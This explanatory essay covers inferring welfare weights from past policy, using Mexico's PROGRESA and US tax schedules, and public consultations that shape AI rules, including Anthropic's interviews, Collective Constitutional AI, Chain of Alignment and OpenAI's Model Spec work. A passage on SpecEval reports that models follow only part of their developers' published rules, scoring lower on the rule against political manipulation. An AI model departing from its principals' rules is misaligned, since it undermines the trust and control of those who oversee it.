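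Economists call this assumption an exclusion restriction. It may not hold here, because the programme's own poverty score took household structure into account. An analyst who rejects it can still fix some of the values and estimate the others, for example by assuming that every household counts equally and inferring which outcomes officials must have valued if so.

### Mexico's PROGRESA programme

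The Mexican government launched PROGRESA in 1997 to give cash to poor households if they saw a doctor regularly or kept their children in school. Payments averaged 197 pesos a month, then about 20 US dollars. For an evaluation in 506 villages, the government picked 320 at random to join in the summer of 1998 and made the other 186 wait until 2000. Within each village, it ranked households by a poverty score. Björkegren and colleagues studied the ranking of 7,767 households that had at least one child aged 5 or under and one aged 6 to 16.

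On average, the programme raised a household's monthly spending by about 16%. It reduced sick days slightly and made almost no difference to missed school days. The effects varied a lot between households, and indigenous households increased their spending more than others.

The table gives the estimates on a logarithmic scale, where zero means no difference. The figures for the ranking alone come from the same model with the gains left out.

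| Characteristic | Ranking alone | Implied welfare weight | Meaning of the implied weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous household | +0.606 | −0.174 | About 16% lower |
| Income | −0.237 | −0.190 | About 12% lower if income doubles |
| One more member | +0.116 | +0.104 | About 11% higher |
| Head of household one year older | −0.020 | −0.016 | About 2% lower |
| Head finished middle school | −1.007 | −0.727 | About 52% lower |

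The paper reports a 17.4% difference for indigenous households, a figure that comes from reading the logarithms directly as percentages. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.225 to −0.042, so the true difference could be much closer to zero.

PROGRESA's ranking gave indigenous households an advantage, but this is not evidence that the programme favoured them, because they also gained much more from the cash. When the researchers simulated a programme that weighted all households equally, the advantage of being indigenous rose from 0.606 to 1.987. Allowing for gains makes much less difference for poorer, larger and less educated households, which the ranking appears to have favoured for reasons other than how much they gained.

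The weights on outcomes are harder to interpret. PROGRESA's policy documents emphasised poverty and the health and education of poor children. But in the estimates, 55% of the programme's average value came from giving the cash at all, about 45% from the rise in spending, and less than 1% from health and schooling together.

This doesn't show that officials were indifferent to children's health. Families decide how to use the money, and for outcomes that families choose, the model measures only the difference between the policy's valuation and the family's own. A weight of zero on sick days could mean that officials cared about them exactly as much as the parents did. The estimates are also imprecise. The estimated value of one more sick day is −0.05, with an interval from −0.52 to 0.56, so even its sign is uncertain. The estimate for a missed school day is −0.48. According to the paper's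 text, the interval for that estimate includes zero, but the table gives −1.33 to −0.03, which just excludes it.

The weight on spending is large and clearly positive, which implies that the programme valued spending more than the families did. Economists call this paternalism. VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026) suggests that designers may have worried that parents spent too little on their children. That worry would have led them to favour families who would spend the cash rather than save it.

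In 2023, the researchers also surveyed 429 Mexican residents about who should get such help. They gave people a series of choices between paying one household and paying another, with varying amounts. Someone who switches when the choice is between 100 pesos for an indigenous household and 107 for another household gives the indigenous household about 7% more weight. That was roughly the median answer, and it was higher than the weight the ranking implied for indigenous households. Residents also put more weight on children's health than the ranking implied, and much less on helping households with less educated heads.

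The government changed the poverty score in 2003. Under the new score, the implied weight for indigenous households was 0.062 on the logarithmic scale, almost the same as the residents' 0.065, and the weight on income was also close to theirs. The mismatch over indigenous households therefore concerns the programme's first years. The residents answered more than two decades later, and Mexicans in 1997 might have given different answers.

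### What depends on the analyst's choices

Whether PROGRESA gave indigenous households less weight than others depends on how the analyst measures spending. The main estimates use the logarithm of spending, which counts a rise from 100 to 110 pesos the same as one from 1,000 to 1,100, so an extra peso counts for more when it goes to a poorer household. When Björkegren and colleagues counted every extra peso equally, the implied weight for indigenous households became positive. If indigenous households start with less, their gains look larger on the logarithmic scale, and a smaller welfare weight is enough to explain the priority they received.

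The sign also changed when the researchers used only the eligibility list instead of the full ranking. In both cases the weight was much smaller than the ranking alone would suggest. The firmer conclusion is that indigenous households' larger gains can explain much of the priority they received. In the published abstract, the researchers claim only that the programme did not assign these households a higher welfare weight.

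The choice of outcomes matters even more, because the method assumes either that the programme had no effect on any outcome left out or that any such effect had no value. When the researchers left out spending, the results came close to those from the ranking alone. An analyst who had measured only health and schooling could therefore have reported that PROGRESA favoured indigenous households.

An analyst must also decide which characteristics officials might have cared about. If officials are prejudiced against a racial group whose members tend to have low incomes, and the analyst leaves race out of the model, the prejudice may look like a preference for people with higher incomes. Björkegren and colleagues advise including both the characteristics that people think should count and those they suspect of causing bias.

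Inferring priorities this way requires good evidence about who gains. PROGRESA's random rollout provided it, but most agencies never run such an experiment. In the hypothetical city with 200 subsidised flats, an analyst inferring weights from past allocations would need to know how much a flat improved each household's chance of a stable home. If the department had always housed the neediest applicants, the analyst would find few equally needy households without flats to compare them with. Statistical methods can sometimes estimate effects without an experiment, but they rest on further assumptions about why some people got help and others didn't.

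Even the PROGRESA experiment could measure only the average amount that families who received cash shared with neighbours who received none. If indigenous families shared more than others, helping them did more good than their own spending shows. The villages in the experiment were also all poor, so the weights may not describe how the government valued poor people relative to the rest of the country.

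### Mistakes and constraints that look like values

The Mexican government chose the first recipients before the experiment had shown who gained most, so officials could act only on the gains they expected. Suppose the officials in the two-household example care equally about A and B. They expect B to gain 100 pesos and wrongly expect A to gain 80, so they rank B first. An analyst who knows that A would have gained 200 concludes that the officials gave B more than twice the weight they gave A. But the officials had only misjudged A's gain, and better information would have changed their decision without changing their values.

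PROGRESA's score could produce such weights without anyone choosing them. Its designers first classified households as poor or not by their income per person. They then built a statistical formula that approximated this classification from characteristics such as housing materials and indigenous language. Communities later reviewed the lists at meetings, which changed the status of a few households. A household may have scored higher for being indigenous because that helped to predict a low income, even if nobody decided how much a gain to an indigenous family should count.

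Political constraints can have the same effect. A minister who needs the votes of a rural party might put that party's supporters at the top of a list, and the weights that fit the list would then seem to show concern for rural poverty. Björkegren and colleagues note that their method also works when several groups deliberate to produce a ranking. In that case, the weights may describe a bargain that none of the groups would have chosen alone.

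Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2021) circulated a draft called *(Machine) Learning what Policymakers Value*, but the published title refers to what policies value. The change fits the limits above, because the estimates describe values that would justify a set of decisions, and the people who made those decisions may never have held them.

### Weights in a tax schedule

Economists have applied the same reasoning to income tax for decades. A government that could redistribute more but doesn't change its tax schedule behaves as if moving another dollar from rich to poor were not worth the cost. Hendren (2020), in *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights*, used all US income tax returns for 2012 to estimate that cost.

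Giving people a dollar through the tax system can cost the government more or less than a dollar, because people respond by changing how much they earn or report. When the government cuts taxes for high earners, their incomes rise and some of the money comes back as tax, so a dollar of tax cut costs about 65 cents. When it expands the main tax credit for low earners, some recipients adjust their earnings to receive more, so an extra dollar for them costs about $1.15. For $1.15, the government could instead give high earners about $1.77. If the existing tax schedule is the best one by the government's own standards, the government must value a dollar for low earners as much as about $1.77 for high earners.

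These weights vary only with income and concern a single outcome, money after tax. The PROGRESA method adds other household characteristics and other outcomes, but it requires knowing how the help affected different people. Hendren's method requires an estimate of how strongly people respond to taxes, and it assumes that the government has chosen the best tax schedule it could.

Hendren mainly uses the weights as prices that show what it costs to move money between income groups, so he doesn't need to claim they are the right values. He also warns that weights from one country or setting may not apply in another. Research on France, for example, found weights close to zero for the highest earners.

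Lockwood and Weinzierl (2016), in *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy*, looked at whether such weights can be read as the values of American society. They applied the method to tax policy from 1979 to 2010 and found that taxes on high earners after 1986 were much lower than conventional economic assumptions would recommend. At most two of these claims can therefore be true:

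- tax policy broadly reflects what the public wants
- the public's beliefs about how people respond to taxes are close to economists' usual estimates
- the public places very little value on an extra dollar for the highest earners

A tax rate alone can't show whether the policymakers who set it hold an unusual belief about behaviour or an unusual value. The economists Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez calculated what would justify a top rate of 42.5%. One possibility is that high earners respond extremely strongly to tax, with their taxable income rising by 0.9% for every 1% increase in the share of each extra dollar they keep. If it rises by a more usual 0.25%, the rate makes sense only if an extra dollar for a very high earner is valued at 72 cents of public money.

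The inferred judgments also changed around a major tax reform in 1986. Before it, policymakers seem to have given high earners much less weight or worried less about how taxes affect behaviour. Lockwood and Weinzierl used the weights to estimate how much welfare the United States lost because incomes grew unequally after 1980. Their estimate was three times as large with weights from before the reform as with later ones.

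### Asking policymakers directly

A researcher could avoid much of this guesswork by asking officials. A choice experiment presents pairs of policies and varies their features until the respondent changes her preference. For example, ministers may have avoided deciding how to trade jobs against repayment in an emergency loan scheme. A researcher could ask one of them to choose between a scheme that saves 1,000 jobs and a second that saves 1,500 but leaves more loans unpaid. If she prefers the second scheme until its extra losses reach £8 million, she values each of the 500 extra jobs at £16,000.

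The method suits the officials Lindblom described, who can compare policies but not rank their aims. It needs no experiment to find out who gains from each option, because the researcher states the results. However, a minister faces no consequences for giving an agreeable answer in a survey, whereas a real allocation costs money and may lose votes. If she is protecting a political compromise, she has reason to give the answer her allies would like.

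Björkegren and colleagues asked residents questions of this kind but did not ask PROGRESA's designers. Lockwood and Weinzierl describe a study that comes closer to politicians' own statements. It inferred welfare weights from the tax changes that Dutch political parties proposed, before any of them had to be enacted. The weights for the highest earners were negative, unless taxes have little effect on how much people work. A negative weight would mean that taking a euro from a rich person counts as a gain even if nobody else receives it. The parties may have held that view, but they may also have misjudged how people would respond to their plans.

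Americans' answers in opinion surveys also conflict with the weights that researchers infer from policy. A large majority say that high earners should pay more tax, and only a minority believe that ordinary citizens' concerns influence officials. This suggests that tax policy gives high earners more weight than the public would. But Lockwood and Weinzierl found in their own survey that such answers may depend on the information people receive beforehand.

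Researchers could learn more by using the two approaches together. Suppose PROGRESA's designers had said that indigenous families should count 10% more than others, and an analyst had shown them that their ranking implied 17% less. They might have replied that they hadn't known how much these families would gain, or that the finance ministry had insisted on the formula. Researchers couldn't get either explanation from the ranking or a questionnaire alone.

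### Whether past decisions should guide a new system

Every system that shares out scarce help uses welfare weights, whether or not its developers have thought about them. In *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) treat the weights as a planner's choice and point out that giving everyone a weight of 1 is also a value judgement. Training a model for accuracy counts each correct prediction equally, whoever it concerns. In one of their examples, a school trains a model to predict which students extra teaching would help to pass an exam. If the school selects students only to raise the number of passes, it ignores who gets the help and how much each student would benefit from passing.

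A developer who has to choose weights could take them from past decisions, which reflect real budgets and disputes. A council that can't agree on what "fairly" means can at least start from its own record. But past decisions also reflect prejudice, factual mistakes and political bargains. A model trained to imitate them directly would learn all of these together, without showing anyone which was which.

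Björkegren and colleagues answer this objection by offering the estimates to policymakers, who can compare them with their own values and change the policy if the two differ. An official might accept the extra weight on large families as intended but reject a lower weight on indigenous ones. The accepted values could then go into the new system's objective function, where other people can see and dispute them.

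To help with that decision, the researchers simulated how PROGRESA would have ranked households under other values if it had still helped the same number of them. The table shows the expected monthly results per child.

| Values used for the ranking | Missed school days | Sick days |
|---|---|---|
| PROGRESA's actual ranking | 0.169 | 0.645 |
| Preferences from the residents' survey | 0.162 | 0.634 |
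| Only schooling counts | 0.146 | 0.641 |
| Only health counts | 0.172 | 0.600 |

Counting only schooling would have reduced missed days by about 14%, but it would have given priority to richer and smaller households. An official who had said that education should come first might reconsider after seeing who would lose their place. She can use the simulation to choose between specific policies, although it is only as reliable as the estimates of who gains.

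The reply works less well for people who have no power over the policy. Officials may accept weights that the affected families would reject, and if only officials see the estimate, the decision stays with them. VoxDev describes how outside groups could use the method without official permission, for example by auditing a proposed vaccine distribution plan and presenting the results at a public hearing. Such a group would need the planned ranking and evidence of how much different people benefit from the vaccine. The researchers have published their data and code for PROGRESA, so a group that thinks they chose the wrong outcomes can rerun the analysis with different ones.

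## Asking large numbers of people what they want from AI

The survey of Mexican residents asked people to choose between two households, so they could express only the preferences the researchers had thought to test. An open-ended interview lets people raise their own goals, but a trained interviewer has to conduct it and someone has to read the transcripts. AI companies have started using language models for both jobs, which makes it possible to interview tens of thousands of people in a week.

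### Anthropic's interviews with Claude users

Anthropic (2025) first used its AI model, Claude, to interview 1,250 professionals: 1,000 from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs. Claude drafted an interview plan from the research goals, and researchers edited it. Claude then interviewed each person by text for 10 to 15 minutes, adapting its follow-up questions to their answers. A researcher analysed the transcripts with Claude's help, and a separate AI tool grouped them by theme and counted how many people had raised each theme.

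In the general workforce, 86% said AI saved them time and 55% were anxious about its effect on their future. What people wanted did not always match what they did. All 125 creative workers wanted to stay in control of their work, but one artist described the split as "60% AI, 40% my ideas". About 97% of participants felt the interview had captured their thoughts well. But people can't report needs that neither they nor the interviewer thought of, and tests with scripted stakeholders are better suited to counting such needs.

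In December 2025, Anthropic opened the interviews to Claude users in general. Its March 2026 study, *What 81,000 people want from AI*, covers 80,508 people in 159 countries, who answered in 70 languages. The interviewer asked what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and whether AI had ever taken a step towards that vision. It also asked whether AI could develop in ways that went against the vision or their values. Claude then assigned each person's main wish to one category.

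| What people most wanted | Share |
|---|---|
| Professional excellence: less routine work, more time for demanding work | 18.8% |
| Personal transformation: growth, health or emotional support | 13.7% |
| Life management: help with schedules and mental load | 13.5% |
| Time freedom: more time for family, friends and leisure | 11.1% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% |
| Societal transformation: progress on problems such as disease and poverty | 9.4% |
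| Entrepreneurship | 8.7% |
| Learning | 8.4% |
| Creative expression | 5.6% |

About 81% said AI had already taken a step towards their vision. Claude could assign a person's worries to more than one category. The most common were unreliable answers (27%), jobs and the economy (22%) and the loss of human autonomy (22%), while 16% feared people would stop thinking for themselves. Nearly 12% thought AI was too restricted, 11% thought it was too agreeable, and 7% feared it might become uncontrollable or cause human extinction.

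Many people began by talking about productivity, then gave a different goal when the interviewer asked what it would make possible. Someone who first wanted AI to answer emails might, when asked, say they wanted evenings with their family, which would move them from the first row of the table to the fourth. The shares therefore depend partly on how much the interviewer probed.

The same people often expressed both wishes and fears. People who valued emotional support from AI were about three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. A developer who acted only on the wish for support could build a system that encourages the dependence some of them fear.

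### Who answered, and who sorted the answers

The participants were volunteers who already found Claude useful enough to keep using it. Nearly half lived in North America or Western Europe, and only about 2,000 lived in sub-Saharan Africa. They also gave their views on AI to Anthropic's own product, which may have made some of them more enthusiastic. Anthropic concedes that its users are not typical and that asking about hopes first may have encouraged positive answers. It argues that the order of the questions cannot fully explain why hopes and fears went together, because the strength of the link varied between topics. That is a reasonable defence of one finding, but it does not address the absence of views from people who never took part.

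The numbers also depend on how Claude sorted the answers. The share of people concerned about unreliability was 27% when Claude classified answers to the question about worries, but 37% when it looked for any substantial mention in the interview. Anthropic published the transcripts from the trial with professionals, so other researchers can sort them differently and see what changes.

Anthropic (2026) also commissioned a conventional survey of the American public. In November and December 2025, the polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 or over, including people who never use AI, and weighted the answers to match the census. Respondents picked their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. The most common choices were curing diseases (48%) and helping people with disabilities (36%). In the interviews, only 9% of people gave solving a societal problem as their main hope for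 AI. Much of this gap probably comes from the questions, because the interviewer asked what AI would do "for you", while the survey asked about hopes for AI in general.

The gap on jobs is just as wide. In the survey, 64% of Americans worried about job losses, whereas about 25% of the North Americans in the interviews raised jobs or the economy as a concern. Using AI might make people less worried. Among survey respondents who used AI at work every day, 54% worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who didn't use AI at all. But even the daily users were more than twice as likely to report the worry as the interviewees. Claude users may differ from other daily users, but most of the gap probably comes from how the questions were asked. The survey listed 20 possible harms and counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried", while the interviewees had to bring up jobs unprompted.

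### A wish is not yet a requirement

When someone says they want "more time with my family", a developer learns what that person values but not what an AI assistant should do. The assistant could answer routine emails without asking, which saves the most time but risks sending something wrong. It could draft replies for the user to approve, or hold back work messages after 6 p.m. A tester could check whether the assistant meets any of these requirements, but a person who wants more time with their family might still reject all three.

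Fulfilling the wish may also depend on people the assistant doesn't control. A French freelance software engineer told Anthropic's interviewer that AI had not changed the ratio of work to rest, because "you just have to run faster and faster". If a client or employer fills the saved hour with more work, the user still misses dinner even though the assistant has met its requirement.

Anthropic's interviews collected people's wishes, and any conversion of those wishes into requirements happens later, inside the company. Anthropic says the interviews inform how it builds Claude, and it planned a further study of users' wellbeing, but it names no rule for Claude that changed as a result. The public may not be happy with this arrangement. In Anthropic's survey, 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, while 43% trusted independent experts. Other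 projects have given the public a larger part in writing the rules.

### Collective Constitutional AI

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation, runs public consultations on AI that it calls alignment assemblies. CIP's *Alignment Assemblies* describes five from 2023. Each focused on one question, and CIP ran most of them with a partner that could use the answer. For OpenAI, CIP asked Americans to rank the language model risks that worried them most. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs asked how government policy should respond to generative AI, and the Creative Commons foundation asked what it should do about AI companies training on openly licensed work. In another assembly, CIP asked policymakers how generative AI would affect democracy.

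CIP expected the ranking of risks to inform the tests that a model must pass before release. The assembly with Anthropic, known as Collective Constitutional AI, had a more direct result, a trained model. The project used constitutional AI, in which a language model compares possible answers against a written list of principles, the constitution, and developers use its judgements as training data.

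About 1,000 Americans, recruited to be broadly representative, used Polis, a website that groups people by how they vote, to propose statements about how an AI should behave and vote on one another's. They contributed more than 1,100 statements and about 38,000 votes. The researchers kept the statements that had support across the groups, merged those that overlapped, and reworded them as instructions for choosing between two answers. These instructions formed the public's constitution. The researchers trained one model on it and another on a constitution Anthropic had written. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The two models did about equally well in language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in a standard test of social stereotypes.

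A test for stereotypes can't establish whether a model behaves as the voters intended. Selecting for broad support also leaves out questions that divide people, where a developer most needs guidance. *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) points out that some constitutional principles are as vague as "Choose the response that has the most good qualities". Even if the public writes such a principle, the model that applies it has to decide what counts as good, and so makes much of the value judgement.

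### Objectives from the public, rules from experts

Konya and colleagues ask the public for objectives and leave the rules to experts. To explain why, they imagine a member of the public, Alice, comparing a chatbot's possible answers to someone in a health crisis. Alice wants the person to survive, so she prefers the answer she thinks will help most. If she has no medical training, she may choose badly. It will then look as if she and a doctor disagree about values, although both want the person to live.

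The researchers tried the method on three classes of mental-health questions, from general information to cases where someone may be in danger. About 300 Americans first discussed online what outcomes a chatbot should bring about or avoid and what values it should respect, writing more than 1,000 statements. About ten people voted on each statement, and software predicted how the others would have voted.

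The researchers scored each statement by its support in whichever demographic group liked it least, so that a large majority could not outvote a group that objected. The language model GPT-4 turned the statements that scored above about 50% into draft objectives, and seven mental-health experts improved the wording. About 300 more Americans then voted on these objectives. The researchers kept those with more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in every group, such as "The user avoids impulsive actions".

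Support for the final sets of objectives was between 96% and 98% overall, and at least 92% in every demographic group. Support had reached 76% in an earlier process of the same kind, which sought public approval for a policy on mental health. Konya and colleagues suggest that people agree more easily on objectives because they don't have to predict what a policy will do. Another explanation is that the objectives contain little anyone could oppose, such as that users should understand their problem better. As Sunstein observed, people can agree on a principle without agreeing on what it requires. The sample was also unusually favourable to AI, with only 19% more concerned than excited about it, compared with 52% in a national poll.

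The experts then developed between 9 and 27 rules for each class of question, working partly from GPT-4 drafts. To discourage impulsive actions, for example, a chatbot should avoid unsolicited advice on personal decisions, such as telling someone to leave a partner. For each rule, several experts judged whether it would help or hurt each objective. If five out of seven thought it would help an objective and one thought it would hurt, the rule scored 5/7 − 1/7 = 0.57 on that objective. A rule's weight, *w*, is its average score over all the objectives.

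To rate a chatbot's answer, another language model grades how well it follows each rule, from −1 for breaking the rule to 1 for following it. If *s* is the grade, the answer's overall score is

(*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + …) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …)

If two rules apply, with weights of 0.6 and 0.2, an answer that follows the first and breaks the second scores (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.5.

To test the rules, mental-health experts judged 65 answers directly against the objectives. Their judgements correlated with the automatic scores at 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. The score also had a 96% chance of ranking an answer that met the objectives above one that didn't. A model with written rules can therefore come close to the judgement of these experts for millions of answers. The test doesn't show whether the rules help users. Nobody observed whether a user avoided an impulsive action, and experts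 supplied both the rules and the judgements used to test them.

The design also leaves some value judgements to the experts. One objective is that users should feel validated and reassured, and another is that they should not come away with a clinically inaccurate idea of mental health. These objectives can conflict, because someone who has misdiagnosed himself may feel validated only if the chatbot agrees with him. The voters ranked the objectives by importance, but the formula for a rule's weight counts them all equally.

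### Public input to OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) examined where the public disagreed with the Model Spec, the company's existing set of rules. The company recruited about 1,000 people who could read English in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. They did not read the Spec. Each saw 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec.

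The participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. This figure compares the answers participants preferred with how one model applied the Spec's rules, so it doesn't measure how many people approve of the Spec. The model's earlier training had included data on human preferences, which may have raised the agreement. Most of the disagreement was about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

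OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into new wording. In one, a model proposed changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes by hand. The manual method took longer but picked up points the model missed, for example that people would want a chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. Staff then reviewed the proposals against safety policy, existing plans and risks the participants had not been asked to consider.

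According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a summary by a company that sells access to AI models, OpenAI adopted a clarification that allows political content written for a broad or unspecified audience. Many participants wanted it to allow more tailored political content, but OpenAI declined because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. Participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI postponed that decision to do more research and product development first.

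There is a good argument for the refusal on political content. A participant who judges one persuasive letter to one voter may see no harm in it, but the same permission would let a campaign send a different letter to every voter in the country. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promises not to let its models be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation, and its *Political campaigning restrictions* forbid campaign messages for particular individuals or groups even if a human checks them first. Still, the company decided which considerations outweighed the participants' preferences. Any employee may propose a change to the Spec, and staff from several parts of the company approve the final text, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). OpenAI says it is less likely to accept changes to rules that rank higher in the Spec's order of authority.

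The participants had also rated and written criteria for a good answer to each request. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned these criteria into checklists. For example, an answer to a question about universal basic income should cite evidence from real trials, which a tester can check. The participants therefore did much of the conversion into testable criteria themselves, one question at a time.

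Their criteria often conflicted. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some people wanted only the advantages, with no moral commentary, and others wanted the chatbot to point out the drawbacks for women. Questions had about 15 criteria on average, and the researchers used language models and human review to select at most four compatible, highly rated criteria for each. The short list for the Senegal question requires the answer to mention gender equality, so it doesn't satisfy the people who wanted only the advantages. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short lists often reflect the dominant views among the participants.

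In a follow-up, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the requests. When two answers had different scores on the checklist, individuals preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The checklist was a better guide to the group's preferences than to any one member's, matching the group's average ranking of two answers about 75% of the time.

### Who can reject the result

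If a company decides that "more time with my family" means sending emails without asking, the people who expressed that wish might want to object. How much they could object depended on when the organisers last consulted them.

| Exercise | Who turned the answers into rules | Last point at which participants had a say |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's interviews | Nobody in the study itself; the company would do so later | The interview |
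| Collective Constitutional AI | Researchers reworded the statements, and a model applied them | The vote on the original statements |
| Chain of Alignment | Mental-health experts, with help from GPT-4 | The vote on the revised objectives |
| OpenAI's exercise on the Model Spec | Researchers and a model, with approval from company staff | The ranking of answers, before anyone drafted a change |

Organisers could show people the answers that a new rule would produce and ask if this was what they meant. A public vote on the finished rules would be simpler, but Konya and colleagues would object that voters would again be guessing at the rules' effects. OpenAI accepts that it could find out whether it had understood people only by asking them directly about a proposed change and its effects on the model's behaviour, but it did not do this. Repeated consultation is expensive, which is one reason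 some researchers are testing AI agents that speak for people while a policy is being drafted.

Participants who win a change to the rules may still not get the behaviour they asked for. *SpecEval* (2025) checked 16 models against their developers' published rules, mainly using each developer's own model as the judge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on average and GPT-4.1 scored 79%, with lower marks on some important rules, including the one against political manipulation. Developers have since replaced both models. OpenAI says its newer models comply better but do not yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training can lag behind changes to the text.

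## Experiments in which AI helps people state what they want

Anthropic's AI interviewer often drew out a second goal behind a person's first answer, but nobody tested whether the second goal described the person's wishes better. Testing this requires comparing people who state what they want unaided with people who do so with an AI's help. Researchers can then check both groups' statements against other evidence, such as the choices those people later make.

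### Questions that predict a person's choices

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment of this kind. In its method, generative active task elicitation (GATE), a language model questions a person and then uses the transcript to predict what the person would decide in new cases. GPT-4 asked the questions and made the predictions, and each person had five minutes to answer.

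The researchers chose three tasks with no single right answer, so the model had to learn about the individual. It predicted which online articles a person would want to read, when the person would think it ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses the person thought a piece of software should accept. The experiment had 388 participants, with 20 to 30 for each method in each task. Depending on the group, the model used one of three kinds of question:

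- open questions, such as what hobbies the person enjoys and why
- yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person likes reading about health and wellness
- made-up cases to judge, such as an article on fusion cuisine that the person might or might not want to read

Other participants wrote a short paragraph about their preferences, which GPT-4 used as its instructions. In the article task, two further groups labelled real news articles by whether they would read them. One group labelled articles picked at random, while the other used active learning, in which software picks the examples whose labels should be most informative. The software sorted the articles into 15 clusters of similar content and took one from each in turn. The other two tasks had no existing collection of examples, so the experiment compares GATE with active learning only for articles.

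Li and colleagues define a good method as one that keeps this sum small:

α*C* + β*D*

where *C* is the time and effort the method costs the person, and *D* is how far the system's decisions differ from the ones the person would have made. The weights α and β set how much each counts. The experiment didn't need values for them, because everyone had the same five minutes and the researchers measured mental effort separately, on a scale from 1 to 7.

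The researchers measured agreement by having the model give a probability that the person would say yes to each new case, then asking the person. A prediction of 80% scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no. The gain was the model's average score minus its average before it knew anything about the person, so a rise from 0.55 to 0.65 would be a gain of 0.10. The researchers also recalculated the gain after every minute and measured the area under the resulting curve, which is larger for a method that gains 0.10 in the first minute than for one that takes all five minutes.

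GATE beat the written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons on the final score and in seven of ten on the area under the curve, so its advantage in prediction was not dependable. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs in every task, though the moral task had too few participants to rule out chance. For articles, the model's questions, especially the open ones, did significantly better than either way of labelling examples. People generally found answering questions less demanding than writing a paragraph, particularly when they only had to say yes or no or judge a case.

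One participant's answers show how a question can reveal a preference that a written instruction misses. The participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, but later accepted "user@domain.edu" when shown it. A model that followed the written rule would have rejected that address. In the email task, giving GPT-4 the participants' paragraphs made its predictions slightly worse than giving it no information about the person. The difference could be due to chance, but contradictions like the one over .edu are a plausible cause.

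The bread task shows the same thing with values. When the model asked about stealing from a large corporation to feed a family, one participant had no problem with it, but objected to stealing to get back at the corporation. Another accepted theft to feed a starving child, but not theft by someone who could afford the bread and had found the shop closed, because of the damage to the shop. People who start from a blank page might write that stealing is acceptable when someone is hungry, without considering the thief's motive or damage to the shop.

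A question can raise a case the person had not considered, and it's easier to judge a case than to write a rule that covers it. A housing official who writes "neediest first" may not have thought about a household that has already turned down two flats, but she could answer a question about it in seconds. Questions about specific cases suit the officials Lindblom described, but only if the model's questions cover the right cases.

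### Follow-up questions from a model and from people

Li and colleagues compared an AI interviewer with no interviewer. Many organisations already employ analysts to interview stakeholders, so they would want to know whether a model's questions are as good as an analyst's. *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (Shen, Singhal and Breaux, 2025) reports two experiments on this with GPT-4o.

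The researchers trained four students, each with at least two years' software engineering experience, who held 14 interviews about how people find apartments, restaurants, hiking trails and clinics. For the first experiment, the researchers picked 20 of the interviewers' questions at random, gave GPT-4o the conversation that came before each one, and told it only to write the next question. One group of 64 online raters scored the model's questions on six-point scales, and another 64 scored the interviewers' questions.

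| Quality | Interviewers | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Clarity | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Likely to draw an informative answer | 4.6 | 4.8 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. That doesn't prove the two sets were equally good, but the model's averages were slightly higher, so there is no sign that its questions were worse.

For the second experiment, the researchers collected 14 common mistakes from published work on interviewing. They include accepting an unclear answer, overlooking alternatives, using jargon, and asking the interviewee to design the solution. Suppose a housing official says the city should help "families in urgent need". An interviewer who moves on has accepted an unclear answer. It would be better to ask, "What would make one family's need more urgent than another's?"

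GPT-4o and an analyst with three years' experience separately checked 30 exchanges from the interviews against the list, and wrote a new question to avoid each mistake they found. In 128 cases, both found the same mistake and wrote a replacement. Raters who didn't know who had written each question thought GPT-4o's version avoided the mistake better in 87 of these cases (68%). On five-point scales, they also scored its questions higher for relevance (4.4 against 3.5), clarity (4.5 against 3.9) and the information they would draw out (4.1 against 3.6).

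These experiments don't show that the list made the difference, because the human competition also changed. In the first experiment, the model competed with several interviewers who had spoken to the person. In the second, it competed with one analyst who had not taken part in the interviews and had to write well over a hundred questions. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue may have made the analyst's questions worse. To isolate the effect of the list, they would have needed to compare GPT-4o's questions with and without it.

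The model also had to avoid only one mistake at a time. When the researchers told it to avoid all 14 at once, it avoided at least 11 in 28 of its 30 questions, but avoided all 14 in only one. Its most common mistake was overlooking alternatives, which it did in nearly three-quarters of the questions. This matters for elicitation because a person who has settled on one option may need a question about the others.

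The raters only read the questions. Nobody asked a stakeholder the model's questions, so neither experiment shows that those questions would have drawn out more information than the interviewers' did. Tests with scripted stakeholders are designed to measure this.

### Rewriting what people have already written

A model can also propose better wording after people have written down what they want. Mircea, Gevrek and colleagues (January 2026) tested this in *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* with 26 software engineering students and professionals in Germany. Each participant wrote five requirements for a new integrated development environment, a program for writing and testing code, using the standard form "As a [user], I want [goal] so that [benefit]".

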